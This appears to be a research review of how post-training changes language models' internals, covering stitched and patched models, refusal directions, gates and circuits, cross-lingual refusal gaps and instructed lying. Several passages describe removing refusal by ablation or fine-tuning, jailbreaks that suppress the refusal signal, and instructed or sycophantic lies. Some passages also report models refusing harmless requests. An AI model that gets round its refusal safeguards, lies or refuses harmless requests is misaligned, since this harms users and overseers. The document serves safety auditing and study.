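The size of the Qwen shift is also uncertain. Zhou at first chose the comparison token t⁻ separately for each type of prompt, and the choices matched in only 2 of 468 pairs. Zhou then switched to one shared comparison token before combining the results. Measured by the target token's logit alone, which requires no comparison token, the Llama shift stays at +4.13, but the Qwen shift falls to +2.15 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 5.05).

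### Checks on the boundary and the coordinates

The interaction was positive in all five model pairs at every boundary Zhou tested between the early and late layers, from 40% of the depth to the start of the final layer, so it did not appear only at one convenient boundary. The average interaction was largest, at 1.80 logits, when the boundary was at 50% of the depth, and fell to 0.34 logits when the late stack was only the final layer.

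Fine-tuning might also have rotated the whole residual stream, so that the new late stack processes the base model's state incorrectly. To test this, Zhou found the rotation that best aligned the two models' states on half of the prompts, then applied it to the other half. The average interaction was 1.609 before the alignment and 1.615 after it. A single rotation therefore doesn't explain the result, though a mismatch that varies from prompt to prompt still could.

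### Authorship judgments that got worse

A four-cell test does not show what information the upstream state contains. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares what a probe finds in a model with what the model answers, using judgments with known correct answers. The study covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. In the main task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text.

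Laubrock scored each text by how much more probable the model found the answer "AI" than "human". He then calculated d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure of how well a judge separates two classes:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts that chance into a position on the standard normal curve. An AUC of 50% gives a d′ of 0, 76% gives about 1, and 92% gives about 2. A negative d′ means that the judge tends to score human texts higher than AI texts. A general tendency to answer "human" doesn't affect d′, because it shifts every score equally. This is useful because in 23 of 36 conditions the models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

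Linear probes separated the classes well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers often scored near zero or below. The post-trained Qwen3-8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments. Classifiers based on word frequencies did about as well as the probes, so the models were failing to use fairly ordinary clues.

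Post-training made the answers worse on average. With the prompt held constant, d′ fell by an average of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), and it fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. The average fall was similar across three wordings of the prompt, but d′ fell with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 combinations.

### Stitching two models together

Laubrock used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another, to find where the decline arises. Zhou's hybrids are also stitched models. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues trace the method to 2015 in *Model Stitching* (2023). Researchers often train an adapter to translate between the two parts, but Laubrock didn't need one because his models came from the same pretrained weights.

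The stitching focused on OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, two 32-layer models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. On the textbook summaries, both declined during supervised fine-tuning. Splitting Apertus after layer 8 gives four cells like Zhou's.

| Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–32 | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | +0.43 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | +0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |
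| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |

The fine-tuned lower layers caused the decline in d′, and in OLMo 2 the first six were enough to produce all of it. The fine-tuned upper layers raised d′ whether they followed the original or the fine-tuned lower layers. If fine-tuning had damaged the last stages of processing, they would have lowered it.

The exact sizes of the effects are less reliable than their location. The third hybrid in the table scored worse than both of its parents, and a hybrid with only one fine-tuned layer at the bottom scored +0.73, better than both of its parents. Of the 36 hybrids, 10 fell reliably outside their parents' range. Only 1 of 28 did on a control task about ordinary facts, but the models judged those facts well, and a small disturbance matters less when a judgment is far from chance. On the short chats, early base layers largely removed the effect of fine-tuning,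 but the first eight fine-tuned layers did not produce it.

### Patching one part of the prompt at a time

Stitching replaces the state at every position. Laubrock also exchanged states only at the positions of the text, or only at the positions after it, which hold the question and the cue for the answer.

At layer 16, halfway through Apertus, replacing the fine-tuned model's states for the text with the base model's changed almost nothing. Replacing its states after the text raised d′ from −0.04 to +0.41, close to the base model's own score. In the reverse direction, the fine-tuned model's states after the text lowered the base model's d′ from +0.43 to −0.42, while its states for the text had no effect. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. By mid-depth, the two versions held interchangeable representations of the text but differed in what they had computed from it at later positions. This result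 and the higher CKA similarity of the text states both fit a changed readout.

In Apertus, the text states in the lower layers carried part of the decline up to layer 12, where they transferred between 22% and 46% of it to the base model. In OLMo 2, the text states carried none of it at any layer.

A patch shows where the difference between two models is at a given depth, but not which weights caused it. In Apertus, replacing the first eight layers is enough to cause or remove the difference, but by layer 16 the difference is at the positions after the text, because attention has already carried information there from the text many times. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes a similar distinction, describing cross-model activation patching as a way to find where information becomes effective during a run.

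### Negated statements that fine-tuning repaired

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true negated statements from false ones perfectly in every base model, with a d′ of 4.54, the maximum for that number of statements. But the OLMo 2 base model's answers scored 0.80, and the Apertus base model's scored −0.88. Supervised fine-tuning raised these scores to 3.36 and 4.54.

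Laubrock trained another probe on statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones. In both base models, it ranked false statements above true ones. It had apparently learned whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the negation. The base models' wrong answers may have followed the same signal, but Laubrock didn't test this statement by statement. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged negated statements perfectly, so there was nothing to repair.

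The stitching results for Apertus show that whether a late change is self-contained depends on the boundary, the layer where the base model's layers end and the fine-tuned ones begin. With the first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, d′ was 4.15, the maximum for the 300 pairs in this test. With 12 base layers it fell to 1.33, and with 16 to −0.94, slightly below the base model's own score. The fine-tuned layers above layer 8 could make the whole repair starting from the base model's state, but those above layer 16 could make none of it. An auditor should therefore try several boundaries before calling a late change self-contained.

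Patching by position then showed how the repair moves through the prompt. Laubrock inserted fine-tuned states into the base model and calculated the share of the repair that they transferred:

share = (patched d′ − base d′) / (fine-tuned d′ − base d′)

For OLMo 2, the results at four layers were:

| Layer | States of the statement | States after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
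| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because each patch was a separate run. From layer 20 onwards, patching the last position alone produced most of the repair, and patching the statement's states produced none.

Replacing only the base model's layer-12 states for the statement with the fine-tuned ones was enough for it to judge well using its own later layers. In OLMo 2, training had corrected the representation, and the original readout could use it. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, with 75% transferred at layer 12, so the fine-tuned model encodes the negation differently even before the question appears.

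In Apertus, the states at the statement never transferred more than 23% of the repair, while the states after it transferred 46% at layer 6 and 96% at layer 10. Most of the repair therefore arose where the model prepares its answer. An auditor who looked only at the states at the statement around layer 12 would find most of the repair in OLMo 2 but miss most of it in Apertus. In two Gemma 3 models, the states after the statement also carried the whole repair from about mid-depth, but these results are less reliable because the models' base versions rarely answered "True" or "False".

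### Teaching a model to use what it represents

Laubrock also tested whether training data can set the direction of a readout. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 authorship judgments of news texts. He used correct labels for some versions and random labels for others.

| Test texts | d′ with random labels | d′ with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 |
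| Textbook summaries | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Short chats | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Probes for authorship worked almost equally well on the model's internal representations of the text before and after this training, so the training had mainly changed how the model used those representations. Performance on chats got worse because the features that distinguish AI news from human news predict the opposite label for chat messages. A probe trained on news in the original base model also tended to rank human chats as more AI-like than AI chats. Its scores correlated strongly with the answers of models trained on correct labels (0.68), but hardly at all with those of models trained on random labels (0.04).

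This experiment does not explain the original decline in authorship judgments. The 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce it, and Laubrock found no authorship judgments in the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 or in a sample of the Apertus data.

### Hybrid models are unnatural

In normal use, no model runs one checkpoint's late layers on another checkpoint's state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that even common interventions within one model produce states that the model would not normally reach. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute, but if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, the intervention can give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

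To find out how often this happens, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models and developed a test to detect them. The test restricts later neurons to their usual range and checks whether the intervention's effect survives. Measuring how far a state was from normal ones worked poorly. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual neuron activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one kind of intervention on grammar questions. The researchers had optimised that intervention while barring it from the direction the model actually uses. These figures are for interventions within one model, and nobody has established the rate for hybrids.

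Unfamiliarity could also explain part of Zhou's interaction. Fine-tuned late layers may have less effect when given the base model's state simply because they have never received such states, whether or not they need a particular concept from the earlier layers. The near-zero results for OpenMath2 and the code model show that crossing two models doesn't always produce a positive interaction, but some models' earlier layers may have changed much more than others'. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that interaction effects in activation patching scale with the distance between the original and replacement states. Tulu's growing interaction may therefore partly reflect states that moved further from the base model's at each stage.

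A hybrid that works well is also only limited evidence that two models represent information in the same way. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched networks trained on different tasks, and clustered random noise, into image classifiers. Stitching without an adapter is a stricter test because no extra training can hide a mismatch. Still, OpenMath2's success on base states shows that its late layers can use those states, but doesn't show that the two models represent mathematics identically.

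*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports a crossed test on one concept, the carry in an addition. The test exchanged the states that represent the carry between the supervised and final versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The interactions at layers 27 and 28 of 32 were −0.03 and −0.06 nats, neither reliably different from zero. This is weak evidence that the later training stages left the use of carries unchanged, because the test used only 15 pairs of problems and the intervention had already failed on a separate controlled set.

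### The four-cell results concern selected tokens

Zhou measures the interaction where two models first disagree, and fine-tuning is likely to matter more there than at an average token. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large. When Zhou scored the same pair of tokens before the models disagreed, only 3% of the interaction remained. But the interaction persisted over fixed continuations of eight further tokens.

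These choices can affect whether an answer is right. On school mathematics problems, Zhou forced Meta's instruction-tuned Llama to use either its own token or the base model's at the first point where the two meaningfully disagreed. The intact instruction-tuned model then continued normally, and it reached the correct answer 74.9% of the time with its own token and 71.7% with the base model's. Zhou didn't let the hybrids write whole answers, so auditors can't use the interaction to determine whether a model with transplanted late layers would keep refusing, or keep giving false answers, over a full conversation.

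## Refusal: from recognising harm to writing a refusal

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise that it is harmful and then write a refusal. Post-training could change either stage, so refusal is a good test of whether fine-tuning alters a concept or its readout. Researchers have now measured both stages in many open models, although the result that started this work seemed to involve only one site.

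### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the average residual stream on harmful instructions with the average on harmless ones, and called the difference the refusal direction. Adding this direction to the residual stream made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous when asked for three of its health benefits. Suppressing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities.

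Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction for every combination of layer and token position they examined, and kept the one that controlled refusal best. This shows that a single direction can control refusal but doesn't rule out others, so checking that direction alone may not tell an auditor everything worth knowing about refusal. The models also refused nearly all the harmful instructions and accepted nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could reflect harm, the coming refusal, or both.

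Later studies found more than one direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues identified families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. The directions for safety and content policy were closer to one another than to those for unclear requests or requests beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between more refusals and more unnecessary ones. The steering results alone would have suggested a single mechanism, but ablation showed that several components of refusal remained.

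### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by studying cases where chat models mistakenly accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one. They read the model's state at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting markers that close the user's turn. At each position, they located one cluster of states for harmful instructions that the model refused and another for harmless instructions that it accepted. They then checked which cluster each of these mistakes was closer to.

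At the end of the instruction, the internal representations of instructions the model wrongly accepted or refused grouped by harm. A harmful instruction that the model went on to accept was closer to the other harmful ones. At the end of the prompt, a few tokens later, the representations grouped by whether the model accepted or refused the instructions, and the same harmful instruction was closer to the harmless ones that the model accepted. A probe can therefore track harm at the end of the instruction and the coming refusal at the end of the prompt.

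Clusters don't show what the model uses, so Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers appended a question asking whether the user's prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless prompts, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

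A reader of the researchers' online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mainly elicits tokens associated with refusal, and that without the forced choice the model sometimes declines and sometimes says something like "No". This weakens half of the result, because a "No" is poor evidence that the model's judgment of harm stayed the same if the refusal direction promotes that word. The other half is more convincing, because the harmfulness direction usually causes refusals but here produced "Certainly".

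Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong. When the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harm signal remained largely unchanged, so this training mainly altered how the models turned that signal into an answer. A detector that used the harm signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of harmful prompts disguised with persuasion techniques, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe content. *HARC* (2026), however, describes attacks that suppress both signals before the model starts its answer, and proposes training that links the two.

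The evidence on unnecessary refusals is mixed. In Zhao's clusters, harmless instructions that the model refused still fell in the harmless group at the end of the instruction. This matches the version of the bleach example in which training changed only the readout. But the study described next, using a diagnostic that combines recognition and writing scores, found that the model also represented such prompts as somewhat more harmful than the harmless prompts it answered.

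### Scoring each layer's contribution

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of 18 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They measured recognition and refusal separately in every attention and MLP module.

For recognition, they trained a linear probe to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using only the vector that one module adds to the residual stream. For refusal, they defined a refusal evidence score for any state h:

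RES(h) = log Σ exp(refusal logits) − log Σ exp(compliance logits)

The logits come from applying the logit lens to h. The first sum is over a list of tokens typical of refusals, and the second is over tokens typical of compliance. RES is the log-odds of a refusal token over a compliance token if the model stopped at that state. With an RES of 2, the refusal tokens together are about 7.4 times as probable as the compliance tokens together.

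The refusal writing score of a module is the change in RES when the module adds its output:

RWS = RES(state after the module) − RES(state before it)

A module could raise this score on every prompt, which would make the model more reluctant in general but no better at telling requests apart. The researchers therefore subtracted the average on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones:

ΔRWS = average RWS on harmful prompts − average RWS on harmless prompts

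If an MLP raises RES by 3 on harmful prompts and by 1 on harmless ones, its ΔRWS is 2. If it raises RES by 3 on both, its ΔRWS is zero.

Averaged over layers, the probes worked better on attention outputs than on MLP outputs in all 36 models, with the largest gap in the early layers. Adding the early attention outputs to the residual stream also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate there. The MLP outputs contained information about harm too, but adding them did not make the prompts easier to separate. The MLPs may have repeated information that attention had already put into the stream.

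The pattern was reversed for writing refusals. In all 18 post-trained models, MLPs wrote more harm-selective refusal evidence than attention did, and the largest contributions came near the end of the network.

### What post-training changed

Post-training did not systematically improve the probes' accuracy for either MLPs or attention. The base models already contained enough information to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. But total harm-selective writing increased in all 18 pairs for MLPs and in only 12 for attention.

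| Measurement | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive MLP writing from the last quarter of the layers (median) | 23% | 64% |
| Negative MLP writing for each unit of positive writing | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Negative attention writing for each unit of positive writing | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| MLP writing on refusal tokens, relative to control tokens | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Attention writing on refusal tokens, relative to control tokens | 0.77 | 1.63 |

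In the base models, the last quarter of the layers contributed slightly less than a quarter of the positive MLP writing, so it was not concentrated near the output. After post-training, those layers contributed almost two thirds. The second and third rows show how much the modules' contributions opposed one another. After post-training, MLPs mostly pushed towards refusal on harmful prompts, while the attention modules' negative contributions still outweighed their positive ones. The last two rows compare the refusal vocabulary with 16 matched control vocabularies, to check that the modules had not just begun to write more strongly in every direction.

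By these measures, the models could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones before post-training, which mainly strengthened the computation that turns this distinction into a refusal.

The increase in MLP writing is better established than the jump from 23% to 64%. Weng's team tested the post-trained models with their chat formatting, just before the answer, but tested the base models at the last token of the input. When the team gave both versions the same input and read the same position, MLP writing still increased in all six pairs tested, but its distribution over the layers varied.

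RES also has the weaknesses of the logit lens. If a middle layer represents a decision to refuse along a direction that the unembedding cannot decode, RES will not change until a later layer converts that representation into one it can. The score therefore shows where refusal can first be decoded as words, which may be later than the layer where the decision forms.

Equal probe accuracy before and after post-training does not prove that the concept stayed the same either. In the Tylenol example, a probe might have separated the two doses in both models, but only the post-trained Claude represented the overdose as unsafe before the user asked anything. Post-training may therefore make a judgment of harm more explicit or make it occur earlier, without making harmful prompts easier for a probe to separate from harmless ones.

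### Refusal waits for the answer

When six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models reasoned before answering, harm remained decodable throughout the reasoning, although the signal weakened in the middle and recovered just before the answer. The total harm-selective writing by MLPs was weak at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the start of the answer. With reasoning turned off, the median there was 13.94.

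Some of this jump is expected, because RES measures the tokens the model is about to output, and a model is seldom about to output an apology in the middle of its reasoning. Low scores at that stage don't show that the refusal is still undetermined. But an auditor who searched for refusal writing only during the reasoning would find very little, even in a model that was going to refuse.

### Testing the link between the two stages

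These measurements show that early attention carries information about harm and that late MLPs write refusals. To test whether early attention influences the late MLPs, Weng's team combined two interventions on matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

1. They ran the model on the harmless prompt and recorded its final refusal evidence, S_clean.
2. They repeated the run with the outputs of selected attention layers taken from the harmful prompt. This gave S_P.
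3. They kept those attention outputs in place but returned selected later MLPs to the outputs they had in the unmodified run. This gave S_P+D.

The total effect of the attention change is S_P − S_clean, and restoring the late MLPs removes S_P − S_P+D of it. If they did not carry the effect, restoring them would remove none of it.

The researchers also let the models write full answers to 100 harmless prompts. These are the results with reasoning turned off:

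| Model | Share of the effect removed | Refusals, unmodified | Refusals with attention changed | Refusals with MLPs also restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 82% | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | under 20% | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, information from attention caused refusals largely through the later MLPs. But in Qwen3.5-9B, the attention change produced no extra refusals, and restoring the MLPs removed little of the shift in the score. Behaviour also changed very little when the models reasoned before answering, so the link is best established for models that answer straight away.

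Restoring many late MLP outputs to their old values might block almost any change from earlier layers, including changes unrelated to refusal. As a control, the team restored attention outputs at the same layers. On prompt pairs that had not been used to choose the layers, restoring MLP outputs removed 27% of the effect in Llama, 79% in Qwen3-8B and 83% in Gemma. Restoring attention outputs removed 19% in Gemma, but increased the effect by 15% in Llama and 35% in Qwen3-8B.

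A second control restored randomly chosen MLPs from the layers after the attention change. For refusals of harmless prompts, restoring the random set removed 30% of the effect in Qwen3-8B, compared with 65% for the selected set. In Gemma, it removed 74%, compared with 82%. The writing stage therefore seems fairly localised in Qwen3-8B but spread over many MLPs in Gemma. In other tests, changing a single attention layer shifted the final refusal evidence without a consistent response from the MLP in the same layer. The information travels further up the network before MLPs act on it.

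### The same concept in six languages

Models often refuse a request in English but comply with the same request in a less common language. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studies this gap in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and major Indian languages. The model has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. Almost all of them use a mixture of experts instead of the usual MLP. Each mixture consists of 128 smaller networks, only a few of which process each token.

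The researchers calculated a harm direction for each of six languages by comparing harmful prompts with matched harmless ones. At layer 11, about 60% of the way through the model, the directions were nearly the same. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between those languages and English.

They then compared the model's states when it refused with its states when it complied. The difference was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. Its size grew from 2.2 units at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. The model seems to represent harm the same way across languages in its middle layers, and to produce the refusal later, along a different direction.

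Perpendicular directions can be causally connected, because later layers can convert one into the other. When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harm direction at layer 10 at every step of generation, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously accepted, and only 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of those harmful requests. But when they strengthened the harm direction for only one step, the extra support for refusal tokens faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. An auditor who ran only the single-step test would have concluded that the direction didn't matter.

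In the last layer, the experts pushed strongly towards refusal and attention pushed almost as strongly against it. Halving the attention output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had accepted, with little damage to its general predictions. Amplifying the experts damaged fluency much more. The experts most associated with harm overlapped between English and the Indian languages at layer 11 but hardly at all at layer 18, which might explain why a shared concept leads to refusal in one language and not in another.

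Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap between languages is not a failure to detect harm, but their evidence does not rule out that a weaker signal contributes. The harm direction was 37.4 units long in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, and probes were about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. Strengthening the direction restored many refusals, which also suggests that the original signal was sometimes too weak. Both the concept and the readout may therefore differ between languages.

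A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had a similar gap, complying with 28% of harmful prompts in Indian languages and 7% in English. In its late layers, it also had experts that promoted refusal and attention that opposed it. The researchers ran it without reasoning, so this comparison does not test their claim that Sarvam assembles a refusal over many steps.

### When a later layer reverses the outcome

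In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) studied models that skip layers to save computation. FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, can skip any of its last 16 layers for a given token. On a set of difficult harmful prompts, it gave harmful answers 42% of the time, compared with 8% for the original model.

A probe on the last input token separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16, halfway through the network. Yet for 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model produced a clear danger signal at layer 20 and still gave a harmful answer. Li and Harris then changed whether a single later layer ran while the model read the prompt. Six refusals became harmful answers, one harmful answer became a refusal, and 170 refusals stayed the same.

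A later layer can therefore reverse the outcome after the model has recognised harm, but it rarely does so alone. About 97% of the refusals remained after the change, so the other layers must have been enough to support most of them.

Which layers were skipped, and when, also mattered. Running all the layers while the model read the prompt reduced harmful answers from 42% to 10%. Running them all only while it wrote the answer reduced the rate to 36%. In a test that restored one layer at a time during reading, restoring layer 18 or layer 20 cut harmful answers from 50% to 22%, while restoring the last layer made no difference. For this model, at least, layers just past the middle of the network seem to contribute more to whether it refuses than the last layer does.

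### A gate in the middle of the network

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) similarly describe refusal as a gate in front of abilities that remain intact. If that is right, the weights that refusal depends on should lie within a short run of layers, which they limited in advance to at most a quarter of the network.

In all three models tested, disabling refusal in a band of five to seven consecutive layers reproduced the effect of disabling it throughout the model. The band made up 11% to 16% of the layers and lay between one third and three quarters of the way through the network, depending on the model.

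The weights behind harmful answers, by contrast, were few but scattered. Removing only about 0.001% of a model's weights greatly reduced its ability to produce harmful content, even when the researchers had disabled refusal. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the search had to include half the layers to reproduce the effect, and in two Qwen models even half was not enough.

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether models without these weights could still recognise harm. Llama still identified essentially all harmful requests, but it also labelled 32% of harmless ones as harmful, up from 2%. The weights for generating, refusing, explaining and detecting harmful content overlapped very little.

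Recognising harm and refusing were less separable when the researchers disabled refusal. With the method they used to locate the gate, the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-14B correctly identified fell from 99% to 18%. With a more selective method, it fell to 63%. The band may therefore contain some of the computation for judging harm as well as the gate, and the search cannot separate their effects.

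Post-training did more than strengthen refusal writing, the effect Weng's team measured. Orgad's team followed OLMo 3 through its stages of training and, with refusal disabled, measured how far they could reduce harmful answers without losing much factual knowledge. The best reduction was 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 94% after preference training. They suggest that training first builds the gate and later concentrates the ability to produce harmful answers in a smaller set of weights, although the experiment doesn't isolate preference training as the cause.

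### Refusal circuits before safety training

Base models sometimes refuse too. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that three of them refused between 16% and 48% of the harmful requests in one dataset. The researchers searched each model for a refusal circuit, a small set of MLP neurons that could produce refusals without the other MLP neurons. They gave every MLP neuron an on–off switch and trained the switches to keep the set small, with the selected neurons producing refusals and the rest producing compliance.

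The resulting circuits contained less than 1% of the model's parameters. On their own, they refused 100% of harmful requests from a dataset that the search had not used. Disabling them almost eliminated refusals in the full base models, while disabling the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

The 100% figure should be treated with caution, because a circuit that refused every prompt would also score 100%. Training the switches could also have made refusal stronger than in the full model, which refused less than half the time. Disabling the circuits provides better evidence, because it affects refusals that the base models already produced. This evidence fits the finding that the components needed for refusal exist before post-training.

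When Yu and colleagues repeated their search for these circuits on the same model, the new circuits shared an average of only 26% of their components with one another. They then tracked one circuit through safety training, starting each search from the previous result. The overlap between successive circuits fell from 98% early on to 78%, and after several steps the overlap with the original circuit was about 60%. An auditor who found one refusal circuit could not treat it as the complete mechanism, or assume that the same neurons would still matter in the next version of the model.

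Limiting safety training to one of these circuits often worked well. For Llama-3-8B, supervised fine-tuning of the circuit reduced successful attacks on one benchmark from 50% to 6%, compared with 17% for ordinary LoRA training, and caused far fewer unnecessary refusals. Across four repeated runs, it also did better than training an equal number of random neurons. But with preference training on Qwen2.5-7B, training random neurons stopped just as many attacks and caused fewer unnecessary refusals. Developers can evidently teach refusal through many parts of a model.

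### How a narrow gate fits into a long pathway

Refusal depends on a narrow band of layers in the middle of the network, even though most refusal writing happens in the last quarter. These findings are compatible because Orgad's search identifies layers that refusal requires, while Weng's score identifies layers where refusal tokens gain probability.

Suppose the middle band writes an amount g along an internal "refuse" direction that the logit lens cannot read. Late MLPs detect this direction and convert it into refusal tokens with strength k, so the final refusal evidence is

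R = k × g

Suppose g = 1 and k = 8 on a harmful prompt. The writing score attributes all 8 units to the late MLPs, because the middle band does not directly change the probability of any refusal token. But if the band stops working, g becomes 0 and the late MLPs write nothing, so the band acts as a gate on their writing. If the base model had the same g but a k of only 2, post-training would have changed only the readout.

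In this account, early attention provides the information about harm that determines g. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, which both teams studied, are compatible with this account. The gate lies within the attention layers that Weng's team changed, roughly 30% to 55% of the way through the model. The MLPs they restored in the attention-versus-MLP control are at about 70%. The refusal direction that Arditi's team found may be part of the signal that travels between the gate and these MLPs.

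Several circuits can also exist alongside a single gate. Many groups of late neurons might turn the same internal signal into a refusal, so separate searches would find different groups even though all of them relied on the middle band. Or there could be several routes through the band. Yu's searches covered only MLP neurons and left attention in place, so every circuit they found could use the same information about harm.

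Researchers could test this directly by disabling the band in a post-trained model and measuring both stages again. If the band is only a gate, probes in earlier layers should still detect harm, while late MLPs should almost stop writing refusals. If the late MLPs still wrote refusals, refusal would have another route through the network, and checking only the band would miss it.

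## Honesty: how lies and sycophantic agreement form across layers

A model may output "The capital of Australia is Sydney" for at least four reasons. It may have learned a false belief in training. The prompt may have contained an instruction to lie. The user may have said they think the answer is Sydney, and the model agreed, which researchers call sycophantic agreement. Or fine-tuning may have made the model dishonest, so that it gives false answers without being told to.

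Comparing a model's internal state with its output might reveal the last three, but not a false belief. Researchers have mostly traced instructed lies and sycophantic agreement, because they can produce both by editing a prompt and then compare the result with an honest answer from the same weights. They have studied dishonesty from fine-tuning much less, although it most closely matches what safety auditors look for.

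### Lying on instruction

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, traced instructed lies through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They used prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" To separate lies from false beliefs, they measured the probability of a wrong answer with and without the instruction:

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(correct answer, given the question)

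P(lying) = 1 − P(correct answer, given the question and the instruction to lie)

If the first is low and the second is high, the model can answer correctly and the instruction causes the falsehood.

The chat format's template tokens come between the question and the answer, marking the change of turn without adding content. When Huan's team applied the logit lens to one lying prompt, "Canberra" ranked first in the late layers at the question mark. At a template token soon after, wrong answers such as "Sydney" and "Perth" appeared instead, and at the last template token the prediction settled on "Melbourne". Candidate answers also appear ahead of time on honest prompts, so this doesn't show that the template tokens matter for lying.

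To test the role of selected components in lying, the researchers set their outputs to zero on 200 prompts and used another model to score how convincing the lies were. The results suggest that lies form in three steps.

1. Around layer 10, attention brings the subject of the question, such as "Australia", to the template tokens.
2. Around layers 11 and 12, attention brings in the words that express the intent to lie.
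3. Around layer 13, the last position reads the combined result and starts to produce the false answer.

MLPs at the template tokens also contribute, mostly in the first 15 layers, and switching them off often made the model give the true answer. The same interventions had little effect when the model was instructed to tell the truth. The layer numbers for the first two steps are approximate because the researchers blocked attention in windows of five layers. They found a similar structure at layers 13 to 23 of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

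They then searched for the attention heads that lying depends on. They first picked the head whose removal reduced lying the most, then the head that reduced it the most when removed along with the first, and so on. They used questions that the model almost always answered correctly when honest and almost always lied about on request. Removing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads brought the rate of wrong answers under the lying instruction down to the ordinary error rate. In another example, when prompted for a made-up answer about Jeff Bezos, the unmodified model described him as a cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads removed, it described him as the founder of Amazon.

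An instructed lie therefore depends on a series of steps, and breaking one of them is enough to stop it, much as disabling a narrow band of layers stops refusals. An auditor who knew which heads to disable could prevent these lies without understanding the steps. But Huan's team compared lying only with honest answering, so the heads might carry unusual instructions in general. If so, disabling them would not stop a model from lying when it hasn't been told to.

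### Opinion heads and answer heads

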